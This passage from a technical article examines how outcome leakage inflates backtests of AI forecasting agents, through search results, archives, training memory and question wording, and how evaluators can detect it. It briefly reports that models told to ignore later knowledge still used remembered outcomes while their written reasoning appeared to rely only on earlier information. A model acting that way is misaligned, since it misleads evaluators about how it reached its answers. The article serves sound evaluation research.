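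The checkers also discarded many of the events, from 24% for weather forecasts to 73% for commodities. Checking raised the share of correct dates from 61% to only 81%. In five of the eight remaining leaks, the recorded date was one day too early. Tan and colleagues consider this minor because their forecasts look three or seven days ahead, but a one-day error is enough to reveal the result of a coin toss held the day after the cutoff.

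### From one result to twenty

If each result has a 1.37% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 20 results is

1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ ≈ 0.24

or 24%. An agent in *OracleProto* typically sees fewer results, because the filter removes more than half of the 20 that its searches can return. For eight results, the chance is about 10%. To keep the chance below 5% for 20 results, the filter would have to reduce the leak rate to about 0.26% per result.

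The independence assumption is doubtful, since a widely reported event can produce several leaking pages for the same question. Leaks then affect fewer questions, but the agent finds more support for the leaked outcome on each one. The results from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, described earlier, suggest some clustering. After filtering, 1.5% of its search results were still flagged as leaks, and each question had about 18 results. If leaks were independent, about 24% of the questions would have had at least one, but 18% did. Many leaks reveal something other than the outcome, so the answer leaks on even fewer questions.

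### How filtering can distort scores

Filtering can also improve a score by removing pages that would have misled an honest forecaster. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts with and without access to old Reddit posts. Search hurt forecasts most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and without search the models usually predicted that they wouldn't. With search, the models found fans' excitement about new releases and took it as evidence that the song would reach number one. A filter that removes speculation about later dates would probably have discarded many of these posts, and the models would then have scored better than they could have at the time.

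Misleading pages can also disappear because publishers update them. If a match preview favoured the losing team and the publisher later replaced it with the final score, a good filter will remove the page, and the agent never sees the wrong prediction. The agent also loses correct predictions this way, so the net effect could be to raise or lower its score.

Figures from Tao and colleagues suggest how large the effect could be. They used a language model with access to the outcomes to classify the live search results behind 574 forecasts. GPT-5.6 Terra had a Brier score of 0.133 when the evidence pointed towards the outcome, 0.266 when it was mixed and 0.387 when it pointed away, as it did for 122 forecasts. If a filter removed enough misleading pages to make the evidence mixed in half of those 122 cases, and the model then scored 0.266 on them, its overall score would improve by about 0.013.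 That is roughly half the gap between the best and worst of the four models in their main comparison.

An evaluator can measure this distortion by running the filter on search results saved before the outcome. These results can't contain leaks, so any change in the score comes from losing permitted pages. Fair coin tosses offer another check, because nothing published before a toss can change a forecaster's expected accuracy. If filtering reduces accuracy on past tosses from 62% to 50%, and the filter had no access to the outcomes, it probably removed a leak.

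### Frozen archives and replay

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) uses an archive of web pages that the forecasting company FutureSearch saved while the benchmark's questions were still open. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, its research agents typically collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question. Once a question has resolved, forecasting agents search these pages without internet access. They can run any query, and the evaluator can repeat the test with a new version of the agent.

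*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, enough to detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. A third edition from FutureSearch has 2,386 questions on its leaderboard.

Saving the pages prevents later edits from leaking the outcome, but the order of the search results can still reveal it. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the second edition orders results using a live Google search, then removes pages outside the archive. This allows the ranking leakage described earlier, and the same query can return different results in different runs.

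*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* avoids this with its own keyword search, which ranks pages using word statistics from documents saved before the cutoff. For a cutoff of 1 July 2026, its archive holds about 20.1 million saved news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. The archive uses the date a page was saved rather than the date printed on it. A page saved before the cutoff was public by then, so nobody has to check each page.

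Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, can cause a subtler ranking leak. It uses an embedding model, a neural network that converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the model was trained on text written after the event, it may connect names that nobody would have connected before. A search for "Yamal" in an archive from early 2022 might then favour the footballer over the gas-producing region. Using an embedding model trained before the events, or only keyword search, prevents this.

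*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) replays an archive of 7.36 million news articles day by day. On each simulated day, the agent can search and open articles published up to that date and revise its forecasts. Web search and download commands are disabled. The archive search combines keyword search with a Qwen3 embedding model released in 2025, which could not have learned the outcomes of the 330 questions because they resolved between January and March 2026.

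An archive can still provide useful evidence. GPT-5.5 answered 24.8% of the FutureSim questions correctly when new articles arrived each day, but only 17.9% when the archive stayed as it was on the first day. The questions had no fixed answer options, so these figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Ye and colleagues built their archive from about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. They enforced the cutoff in the database, so the agent's five search and lookup tools can return only items created before it, whatever the agent asks for. With this archive, search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

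That improvement may overstate how much search helps on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions, keeping only those for which the archive strongly supported what happened. They also removed posts with a voting score below 5 or fewer than three comments. Anyone using such a rule should check when the votes and comments were counted, because later events could influence which posts remain.

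Evaluators can also save search results instead of building an archive to search. Tao and colleagues did this in ForecastGym, which queried four search services every two days while the questions were open. Agents later read the results in the order they arrived. This preserves each service's ranking at the time, so later events can't affect which pages rank highly. The first release covers 150 questions and about 131,000 results, and the searches cost about $130. But agents can read only what the original queries found, so testing a different way of searching requires new questions and another round of live collection.

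Pages missing from a search archive can lower a model's scores. When the models in ForecastGym did much worse than the betting market, the most common reason was that their search results lacked a fact that was already public. Goel and colleagues note that their archive lacks social media posts. Archives also become less useful for testing as newer models learn the outcomes in training. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* reports that the 299 questions in the first edition of Bench to the Future predate the training cutoffs of most leading models.

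An evaluator can search all of a frozen archive, unlike the live web, to check whether it contains the outcomes of unpredictable events. If the archive contains previews of 200 lottery draws, a program can look for each set of winning numbers in every document. If the program finds none but the agent still beats chance, the next places to look are the search ranking and the channels other than search.

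### Live questions

ForecastBench and FutureX use questions about events that haven't happened yet. A search tool can't return their outcomes, so there is no need to filter its results or limit it to an archive. ForecastBench collects new questions every day from nine sources and updates its leaderboard as they resolve, while FutureX releases questions weekly.

The outcome must still be open when the agent answers. A question about whether a film's review score will pass 90 by Friday may be settled on Wednesday. To avoid this, ForecastGym ends collection at the earliest of the question's deadline, the start of the event and settlement. Other live tests can use the same rule for accepting answers.

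The main drawback is the wait for scores. FutureSearch describes a competition in which forecasting had closed but the score would arrive only after 1 August. It argues that such waits push teams to release whatever looked good in development and rely on the leaderboard to find out whether it works. By the time a team learns that a change made the agent worse, it may have built several more changes on top of it.

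Live tests are also hard to repeat because the evidence changes quickly. When Tao and colleagues searched again two days later, 71% of the web addresses were new. If an agent scores better on Thursday than on Tuesday, the improvement may come from the news rather than the agent. Testing all versions at the same time solves this problem, but a version built next month will have to answer different questions.

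Live rounds are also often small. ForecastGym had 144 settled questions. If forecasts varied as much from question to question as in the second edition of Bench to the Future, the smallest difference in Brier score that a test of that size could reliably detect would be about 0.013, compared with 0.004 for 1,417 questions.

### Choosing a remedy

For quick development, a frozen archive is usually best because the team can test a change the same day and rerun old versions on the same evidence. If no archive covers the questions, live search with both a date filter and a text filter is a reasonable substitute. A date filter alone is risky even for rough comparisons, because a team that tries 20 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score may be choosing the version that is best at finding leaked outcomes. The team should include past lottery draws and coin tosses in every test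 and check the scores on those questions separately.

A published comparison should give every model the same evidence. If it compares how well models reason, saved search results are enough. If it also compares how well they search, it needs an archive that accepts new queries and a ranking that doesn't use later information. All models should use the same search service, or the evaluator should report the service as part of each system. In ForecastGym, switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models. An evaluator who uses a text filter should report how many questions still had a leak after filtering and what share of the results the filter removed.

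High-stakes claims, for example that a system forecasts well enough to guide a government's decisions, should rest mainly on evidence from live questions. The evaluator should lock the system's answers before the events begin and decide in advance how many questions to ask and how to score them. If the evaluator also saves every search result, other researchers can replay the test later. One round of 150 questions is unlikely to be enough, especially if many of them depend on the same few events, so the evidence should come from several rounds spread over months.

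## Outcomes remembered from training

A model without search or file access can still give the correct result of a past event, because its training text may have reported it. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. If hundreds of articles mention who won an election, the winner's name becomes a likely answer to a question about it. The training text doesn't have to contain the question or even report the result, since an article about a governor's first budget also reveals who won the governor's race.

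Evaluators usually rely on the developer's stated training cutoff to decide which outcomes a model could have seen, but that date is only an estimate. Sarkar and Vafa note that Meta's Llama 2 has two cutoffs, September 2022 for its main training data and July 2023 for the data used in a later stage of tuning. Zhang and Stadie had only a year, 2026, for the cutoff of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models they tested. They also point out that a model may know little about the last weeks before its cutoff, because training data takes time to collect.

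### Earnings calls and elections

In an early test, published in 2024, Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 earnings calls (companies' presentations of their results to investors) from September to November 2019. They told the model to consider only information up to the call and asked what risks the company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which nobody had coined at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0%, compared with 2.2% when the researchers asked about 2019 using calls from 2018.

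The term "COVID-19" can't have come from a 2019 call, so it must have come from training. But this test doesn't show how much such knowledge improves a forecast. To measure this, Sarkar and Vafa used the House races from 2014 to 2022 mentioned earlier, 732 in all. They gave the model the year, the names of the two leading candidates and their biographies from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. The model was 70–80% accurate on races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote.

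The result could also come from clues in the biographies rather than from memory. As noted earlier, the biographies usually reveal the incumbent, and they may also contain information added after the election. Sarkar and Vafa downloaded them years after most of the races and report no check for later additions. If a winner's page lists the seat among the offices held, the prompt contains the answer. That would still be leakage, but a model with no memory of the election would benefit just as much.

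The 2022 races took place in November, two months after the stated end of Llama 2's main training data, and the election test used the version of the model without the later tuning. High accuracy on those races would therefore be evidence that the model relied on the biographies rather than memory, but the paper reports accuracy by margin of victory, not by year. An evaluator repeating the test could use copies of the biographies saved before each election, or give the model only the names and the year. Until someone does this, the House result is suggestive evidence of memory, while the "COVID-19" result is conclusive.

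### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Instructions can reduce leakage without stopping it. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers when Sarkar and Vafa included an instruction to consider only information up to the call, and in 12.2% when they removed it. Hiding names was also unreliable. GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of 100 calls after the researchers deleted its name, and in 61% after they also deleted its products. When they deleted dates instead, the years GPT-4 guessed correlated at 0.79 with the real ones.

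*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on several tasks. In one, the model had to assume an earlier date and predict a large technology company's share price a year later. In another, it had to give the exact date of a disaster or other surprise that was still a week away. For both, the researchers included only cases in which the model knew the answer when asked directly. A price within 3% of the real one or a correct event date counted as a leak. In a third task, the model had to list notable research papers published before the assumed date, and any later paper counted as a leak. The table shows leakage rates without and with an instruction not to use later information.

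| Model | Share prices | Event dates, one week ahead | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% → 7% | 67% → 38% | 82% → 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% → 44% | 60% → 27% | 66% → 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% → 6% | 97% → 98% | 78% → 77% |

The 3% rule can misclassify a good forecast as a leak, but luck can't explain rates near 90%. The instruction worked best on GPT-4o's share price predictions, but it also increased their average difference from human analysts' predictions from $72 to $491. GPT-4o had stopped giving the remembered price, but its new answers were not sensible forecasts. An evaluator who uses such an instruction may therefore underestimate a model's skill on some questions and still count leaked answers on others.

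Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt about a time traveller who remembers next year's lottery numbers but must act as if they were unknown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked 70% of the share prices.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is using remembered outcomes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models told to ignore anything they knew from after a set date kept an advantage on questions from before their training cutoff, even when their reasoning appeared to use only earlier information. This was also true of models trained specifically to reason.

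### Asking with only a date

Gao and colleagues test memory by asking for an outcome without giving the model anything to reason from. Their query names a company and a date and asks whether the share price closed up or down that day. The model must answer from recall with a single word: "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers then read the probability that the model assigns to each word and calculate a score called Lookahead Propensity:

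LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A score near 1 means that the model commits to a direction. A score near 0 means that it answers "unknown".

In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up" when given only the company's name, ticker symbol and that date.

Llama 3.3's training data ends in December 2023. For dates from 2012 to 2023, 23% of scores were 0.95 or higher. For 2024, none of the 7,806 queries produced a score as high as 0.0001.

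This collapse links the score to training but doesn't show that the model recalls the right direction. A model could have learned to answer "unknown" for any date after its cutoff and to guess confidently for earlier ones. So Gao and colleagues compared the answers with actual share prices. Returns tended to be higher when the model leaned towards "up", but only on dates with high scores. An evaluator who adapts the query to coin tosses also needs to compare answers with actual results, because some models confidently answer "heads" almost every time.

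The researchers also tested whether memory affects ordinary forecasts. They had the model rate news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company's share price. The ratings predicted the next day's return better on dates with high LAP scores, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the score strengthened the relationship by about a third. Memory would have this effect, but the news itself might too. Scores were highest in 2020, when news coverage was unusually heavy and headlines may have moved prices more. The pattern disappeared in 2024, as the memory explanation predicts, but the scores that year were all so close to zero that there was hardly any variation to test.

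### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff misleads

A more common check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and takes better scores on the older questions to mean that the model remembers the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can fail. In their test described earlier, which used questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, four of the five models did better on the older half. The gap between the halves was 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human crowds or betting markets. The check would therefore have wrongly flagged all four models for memorisation.

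The reason is recency. As mentioned earlier, models know more about the period close to their cutoff. If a model's training text ends in December, that month's polls help it more with a question about February than with one about August. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest range of dates. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all the models to that range, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports that differences in question difficulty don't explain the advantage it found, but recency may have contributed.

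Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. Leakage is the difference between the Brier score the model would have had without remembering any outcomes and the score it got. On questions from before the training cutoff, the evaluator can see only the score it got. If that score is 0.15, the score without leakage could also be 0.15, meaning there was no leakage, or it could be 0.20 or, in principle, anything up to 1. Zhang and Stadie prove that all these possibilities fit the same observed scores, so the evaluator needs information from outside the backtest.

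Recent knowledge doesn't help predict fair coin tosses, so a Brier score below 0.25 on tosses from before the training cutoff directly measures leakage, apart from luck. The amount of leakage on coin tosses doesn't carry over to events that received more coverage.

### Using a jump or a matched model

For ordinary questions, the cutoff date can help separate memory of outcomes from the benefit of recent information. Accuracy without leakage should change gradually over time, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden worsening of the Brier score there is a sign of leakage. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures leakage only close to the cutoff. It can understate the leakage because the training data may contain little about the latest events. Some events just after the cutoff, such as an election with lopsided polls, were also practically decided before it, so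 the model can predict them without leakage.

Another option is to compare the suspect model with a clean one, whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the suspect model has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, and the clean model scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same questions. The clean model's score gets worse by 0.04 without any leakage. If recency affects both models equally, it also explains 0.04 of the 0.06 increase in the suspect model's score, and the remaining 0.02 is leakage. The suspect model's corrected score on the older questions is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16.

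The two models don't have to be equally good, but their accuracy must change with time in the same way. A weak clean model may gain so little from recent knowledge that its scores hardly change, and the suspect model's gain from recent knowledge is then counted as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model for Qwen3.5, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a closer match, they found no significant leakage.

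### Finding a planted leak

Zhang and Stadie tested the jump method on the pair of models described earlier, which were trained on the same documents except that only one was given the outcomes. All the planted outcomes came from before April 2026, which served as an artificial cutoff. The model trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at that date, compared with 0.012 for the other. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff four months earlier.

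The method detected the leak but overstated its size. The planted outcomes had improved the Brier score by only 0.024 per question on average. Since 83% of them were No, the model had also learned to lean towards No on questions it had read nothing about. This worsened its score little before the cutoff, when fewer than 20% of questions resolved Yes, but more afterwards, when about 36% did. The jump therefore included both the benefit of remembered outcomes before the cutoff and the harm from leaning towards No after it.

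Simply comparing scores before and after the cutoff would also have worked here. The gap was 0.053 for the model that had read the outcomes and 0.001 for the one that hadn't. The experiment therefore confirms that a leak produces a jump, but it didn't test whether the method works when there is a strong recency effect.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model may remember an outcome only vaguely. Zhang and Stadie describe this as a pull towards the truth:

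P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here H is the forecast the model would have made honestly, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), P is the forecast it actually makes, and w is how far memory moves the forecast, from 0 for not at all to 1 for all the way. Subtracting Y from both sides gives the remaining error:

P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y)

The Brier score squares this error, so the honest score (H − Y)² shrinks to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². The share that memory removes is

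1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

A model that moves its forecast halfway to the actual outcome therefore removes 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of its Brier error. The table shows the effect for a fair coin, where the honest forecast is 50%.

| w | Forecast for heads, before a head | Error removed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 19% | 0.2025 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 51% | 0.1225 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 0.0625 |
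| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Gao and colleagues' earlier equation gives the same result for a coin if w equals γL. The version here also works when the honest forecast is not the best possible one.

An evaluator can calculate w from the Brier score. If memory affects every forecast equally, a score of B on fair coins implies w = 1 − 2√B, so a score of 0.16 gives w = 0.2. But a model that has memorized 36% of the outcomes, forecasts those with certainty, and gives 50% on the rest could get the same score. The confidence threshold described earlier would reveal such a model.

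On other events, memory helps more when the honest forecast would have been further from the outcome. Suppose the honest forecast is 80% and w is 0.5. If the event happens, memory improves the score from 0.04 to 0.01. If it doesn't, memory improves the score from 0.64 to 0.16, a gain 16 times as large.

The planted outcomes partly support this. On questions with 64 planted documents each, planting outcomes improved the score by 0.010 in the fifth of questions where the clean model had the smallest errors and by 0.128 in the fifth where it had the largest. But errors can only be calculated once the outcome is known. When Zhang and Stadie instead sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the most uncertain third improved by 0.053, compared with the 0.127 the formula had predicted and 0.068 in each of the other two thirds. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but the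 same amount of training text seems to move some forecasts much less than others, so an evaluator shouldn't assume a single value of w for a whole question set.

### Results on recent models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models from other companies for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. In a separate test with GPT-5 as the clean model, they found no significant leakage in any of five models, including Qwen3.5.

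The models may still have some leakage. The smallest effects the tests could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11, so the tests could miss a leak as large as the one produced by planting 16 documents per question.

Zhang and Stadie found a jump in one comparison, between GPT-5.5 and forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench. Those forecasts can't contain remembered outcomes because the models submitted them before the questions resolved. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, but jumps at other dates were no larger than 0.048.

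The same model's jump was only 0.034 when measured against other companies' models. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorised many of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leak. GPT-5.5 therefore probably remembers some outcomes, but the average benefit may be well below 0.078, because the jump in the planted experiment was about twice the real effect.

Leakage was clearest on programming problems, where earlier research had already documented it. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's solve rate was 9.0 percentage points higher on problems published before its cutoff than on those published after it, and the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

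### Flagging confident, unanimous answers

Some researchers look for memorised questions by checking whether several models are all extremely confident and correct. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Removing the 154 flagged questions (27.1%) raised GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.183 to 0.242.

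The rule also removes easy questions. The Metaculus community forecast before the outcomes were known, yet its score worsened too, from 0.084 to 0.100, so the loss of easy questions must account for part of the change.

The rule can make a model without leakage look worse than chance because it discards confident forecasts only when they are right. Suppose three models without leakage give the same forecasts on 400 questions. On 100 questions they put 97% on one outcome and are right 97 times, and on the other 300 they forecast 50%. Each model's Brier score is 0.195. After the rule removes the 97 correct forecasts, the score is 0.257, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

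The rule also misses partial memories. A model that partly remembers a coin toss, and so moves halfway from 50% to 100%, gives the correct side 75%, far below the threshold. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors are similar. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of pairs of models.

He argues that leakage improves accuracy without biasing forecasts towards Yes or No. The planted experiment contradicts this, since reading mostly negative outcomes made the model lean towards No in general. Flagged questions are a reasonable place to start looking for leaks, but counting them gives a poor estimate of how many questions leaked. The confidence threshold is a better test on fair coins because it also counts confident wrong answers.

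### Later events and models trained on older text

The most reliable remedy is to test a model on events that happened after its release. This avoids relying on the stated cutoff, because a released model can't have learned from text that didn't exist yet. But the model must not change after release. Sarkar and Vafa chose Llama 2 partly because its weights are fixed, whereas companies often update the models they offer online. An evaluator should therefore use downloadable weights or a dated version that the provider promises not to change. Live questions are always about events after the release, and a backtest can be too, once enough of those events have resolved. However, each new model requires new questions.

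Research on earlier decades needs a different approach, such as using models trained only on older text, as the study of economic growth did with ChronoGPT. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a version of ChronoGPT and of a companion model, ChronoBERT, for each year from 1999 to 2024. The first pair was trained on 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text published before 2000. They then added later text year by year, 65 billion tokens in all.

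Sarkar and Vafa warn that later knowledge can also enter through the choice of texts, even when the texts themselves are old. If an archive covers only companies that survived until today, a model trained on its old articles will overestimate how well small companies did, because the companies that failed are missing.

Training such models is laborious because every cutoff requires carefully selected text and new training, as *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes. The resulting models are also much weaker than current systems. He et al. compare ChronoGPT's language ability with that of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A newer version in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) can follow instructions, and the paper suggests comparing it with ordinary models of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate how much the ordinary models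 benefit from later knowledge.

He and colleagues made a similar comparison with share prices. A trading strategy based on ChronoBERT earned about as much for its risk as one based on Llama 3.1, so they concluded that later knowledge had given Llama little advantage. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding of signs of memory in a similar task. He and colleagues used the models only to turn headlines into lists of numbers, then fitted a separate statistical model to past returns. That probably leaves less room for a remembered price to affect the forecast than asking the models for a prediction.

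A chronologically trained model can at best help set the baseline for a leak test of a current system. As the growth questions showed, even a model with no memory of the outcomes can score above 0.5. A chronologically trained model can't replace the system under test, because a model old enough to have none of the outcomes in its training data also lacks much of the knowledge that the current system may legitimately use.

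## What question wording, dates, order and metadata give away

A model with no tools and no memory of the outcomes can still beat chance if the test contains clues to them. These clues may lie in which questions the evaluator kept, or in the questions' wording, order or metadata. The model receives them before its first search, so a search filter cannot remove them.

### Questions that could have resolved only one way

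Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question, asked in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death resolved the question, so it could be included in a 2025 backtest. A forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because nobody could have confirmed that answer before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

When a question with a distant deadline has already resolved, the answer is often Yes. A 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and others includes the question of whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. That question can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve No only when 2036 arrives. If an evaluator collects resolved questions in 2024, every question of this type will have resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the dataset resolved early and therefore needs no forecasting.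 In PROPHET, another benchmark, all questions had resolved by August 2024, and at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that.

These shares are large enough to matter. Knowing the answers to 10% of a question set improves the overall Brier score by 0.025 if an honest forecaster would have said 50% on those questions, and by 0.064 if the honest forecast was 20% and all the events happened. For comparison, the best and worst models in ForecastGym were 0.027 apart.

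The remedy is to keep a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. The question about the Queen has met this condition since what would have been her hundredth birthday, and the one about Sudan will meet it in 2036. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on questions from Polymarket and restricted its test set to those originally scheduled to close by the time the researchers built the dataset. The original closing date is the right one to use because a market may close early when the event happens. Hiding the test date from the model is a weaker remedy because the model may find the date in its instructions or guess it.

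An evaluator could also shorten the deadlines, but only by a rule that ignores the outcomes, such as setting each deadline one year after the question opened. Moving each deadline to just after the event would make the deadline a clue to the outcome.

Conditional questions can cause a similar leak. Suppose a platform asks whether the president will sign a bill within ten days if it passes, and cancels the question if the bill fails. If the evaluator drops cancelled questions, a forecaster that sees this one can infer that the bill passed, which may answer another question in the set.

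Lottery jackpots can reveal this kind of leak. A question about whether anyone will win a jackpot before 1 December resolves Yes on the night of a win, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. If an evaluator in October collects only the questions that have already resolved, all of them will be Yes, and a model that infers this will do much better than one that forecasts the base rate. Coin tosses at a fixed time wouldn't show the leak, because the question resolves at the same moment whether the coin lands heads or tails.

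### Questions written from later news

Forecasting platforms produce too few good questions for some purposes, so researchers also have language models write questions from news articles. For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions written this way from articles published between 2020 and 2024. The model reads an article and writes questions that the article answers, phrased as if nobody knew the answer yet.

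News articles mostly report things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster would normally put the chance close to zero, but would rightly put it much higher after learning that the question came from a news article. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

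Dai and colleagues tried to balance the answers by having the model write two true-or-false questions per article, the first with the answer Yes and the second No. This prevents a forecaster from scoring well by always saying Yes, but the Yes and No questions can still be worded differently. One of the No questions asks whether the key witness in a New York trial will be "someone other than" Michael Cohen. The phrase makes most sense if the writer already knew the witness was Cohen.

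To find out how much such wording reveals, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to predict the answers from the questions alone. The model was too old to have been trained on text about the events. The paper's main text reports accuracies above 80% on the yes-or-no questions, where chance was 50%. Its appendix instead reports up to 80% on the questions with four options, where chance was 25%. Both figures are far above chance, but the second would be much more serious. The researchers then used a newer model and better instructions to write their own questions by the same method, and DeBERTa still scored 55% on those with four options. On questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%.

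Sometimes the question contains the answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a model to generate questions from about 248,000 news articles, with short answers such as a name or a place. They told the model not to reveal the answers, yet over 40% of the 157,260 questions they selected contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote the passages that gave the answer away or rejected the question. This dealt with about 90% of these cases, and a search for the exact answer text caught the rest. They had to discard only about 6,800 questions.

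Training on 30,000 questions that had not been filtered for leaks also made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Once the leaks were removed, training on the same number of questions improved its forecasting.

A text search can't catch a description that identifies the answer without naming it, and it is useless for yes-or-no questions. It also misses facts assumed in a question's wording. One example from Chandak and colleagues asks who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The question doesn't name the winner, Yulia Svyrydenko, but it reveals that there will be a new prime minister. Their forecasting system could read articles only up to a month before each question resolved, so the question may have been its first evidence of the change.

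### Running a question-only check

An evaluator can repeat the DeBERTa test on any question set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a version for tests of image understanding, which checks whether a model can answer without seeing the image. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and have it answer the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. They then compare the overall score with the same model's score before training on any of the questions.

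This comparison separates what the model already knew from patterns in the test. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, training raised a text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7, partly because over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, training hardly changed the score. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge it already had. In a forecasting test, a high score before training would suggest that the model remembers the outcomes, and a rise after training would suggest that the questions contain clues.

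The check takes little compute, about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues also use a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It trains in seconds on an ordinary computer and shows which features drive its predictions.

When forecasting questions are split for training and testing, those about the same event should stay in the same part. Otherwise, the classifier can learn the outcome from one question and apply it to another. UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* describes the same problem in medicine, where X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and the test data. Paleka and colleagues avoided the problem by training on earlier questions and testing on later ones.

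On fair coin flips, a reliable score above 50% in this check indicates a leak. On ordinary questions, the classifier may also learn legitimate base rates, such as how few songs reach number one. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can apply the trained classifier to questions that people wrote before the outcome. It should still benefit from base rates there, but no longer from quirks of the original question set.

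In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained classifiers to separate real from fake news on a popular collection of about 45,000 articles. They scored above 0.98 on held-out articles from the same collection (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, their AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers had clearly learned little about truth in general, though they may still have learned something useful, since the texts in the two collections also differ in length and style.

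When the check finds clues, one option is to delete the questions that the classifier answered best. Brown and colleagues tested this kind of pruning on VSI-Bench, using hand-written rules that removed 54% of the questions. A model's score without the images fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with them fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random did not change the gap between the two scores on average.

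In a forecasting test, however, deleting the questions that a classifier got right selects questions by outcome. Suppose a classifier guesses 200 fair flips and gets 100 right by luck. If the evaluator deletes 50 of the correct ones, the same guesses score 50 out of 150, and any model that guesses similarly will appear worse than chance. It is safer to rewrite the questions or to drop every question that uses a revealing template, whatever its answer.

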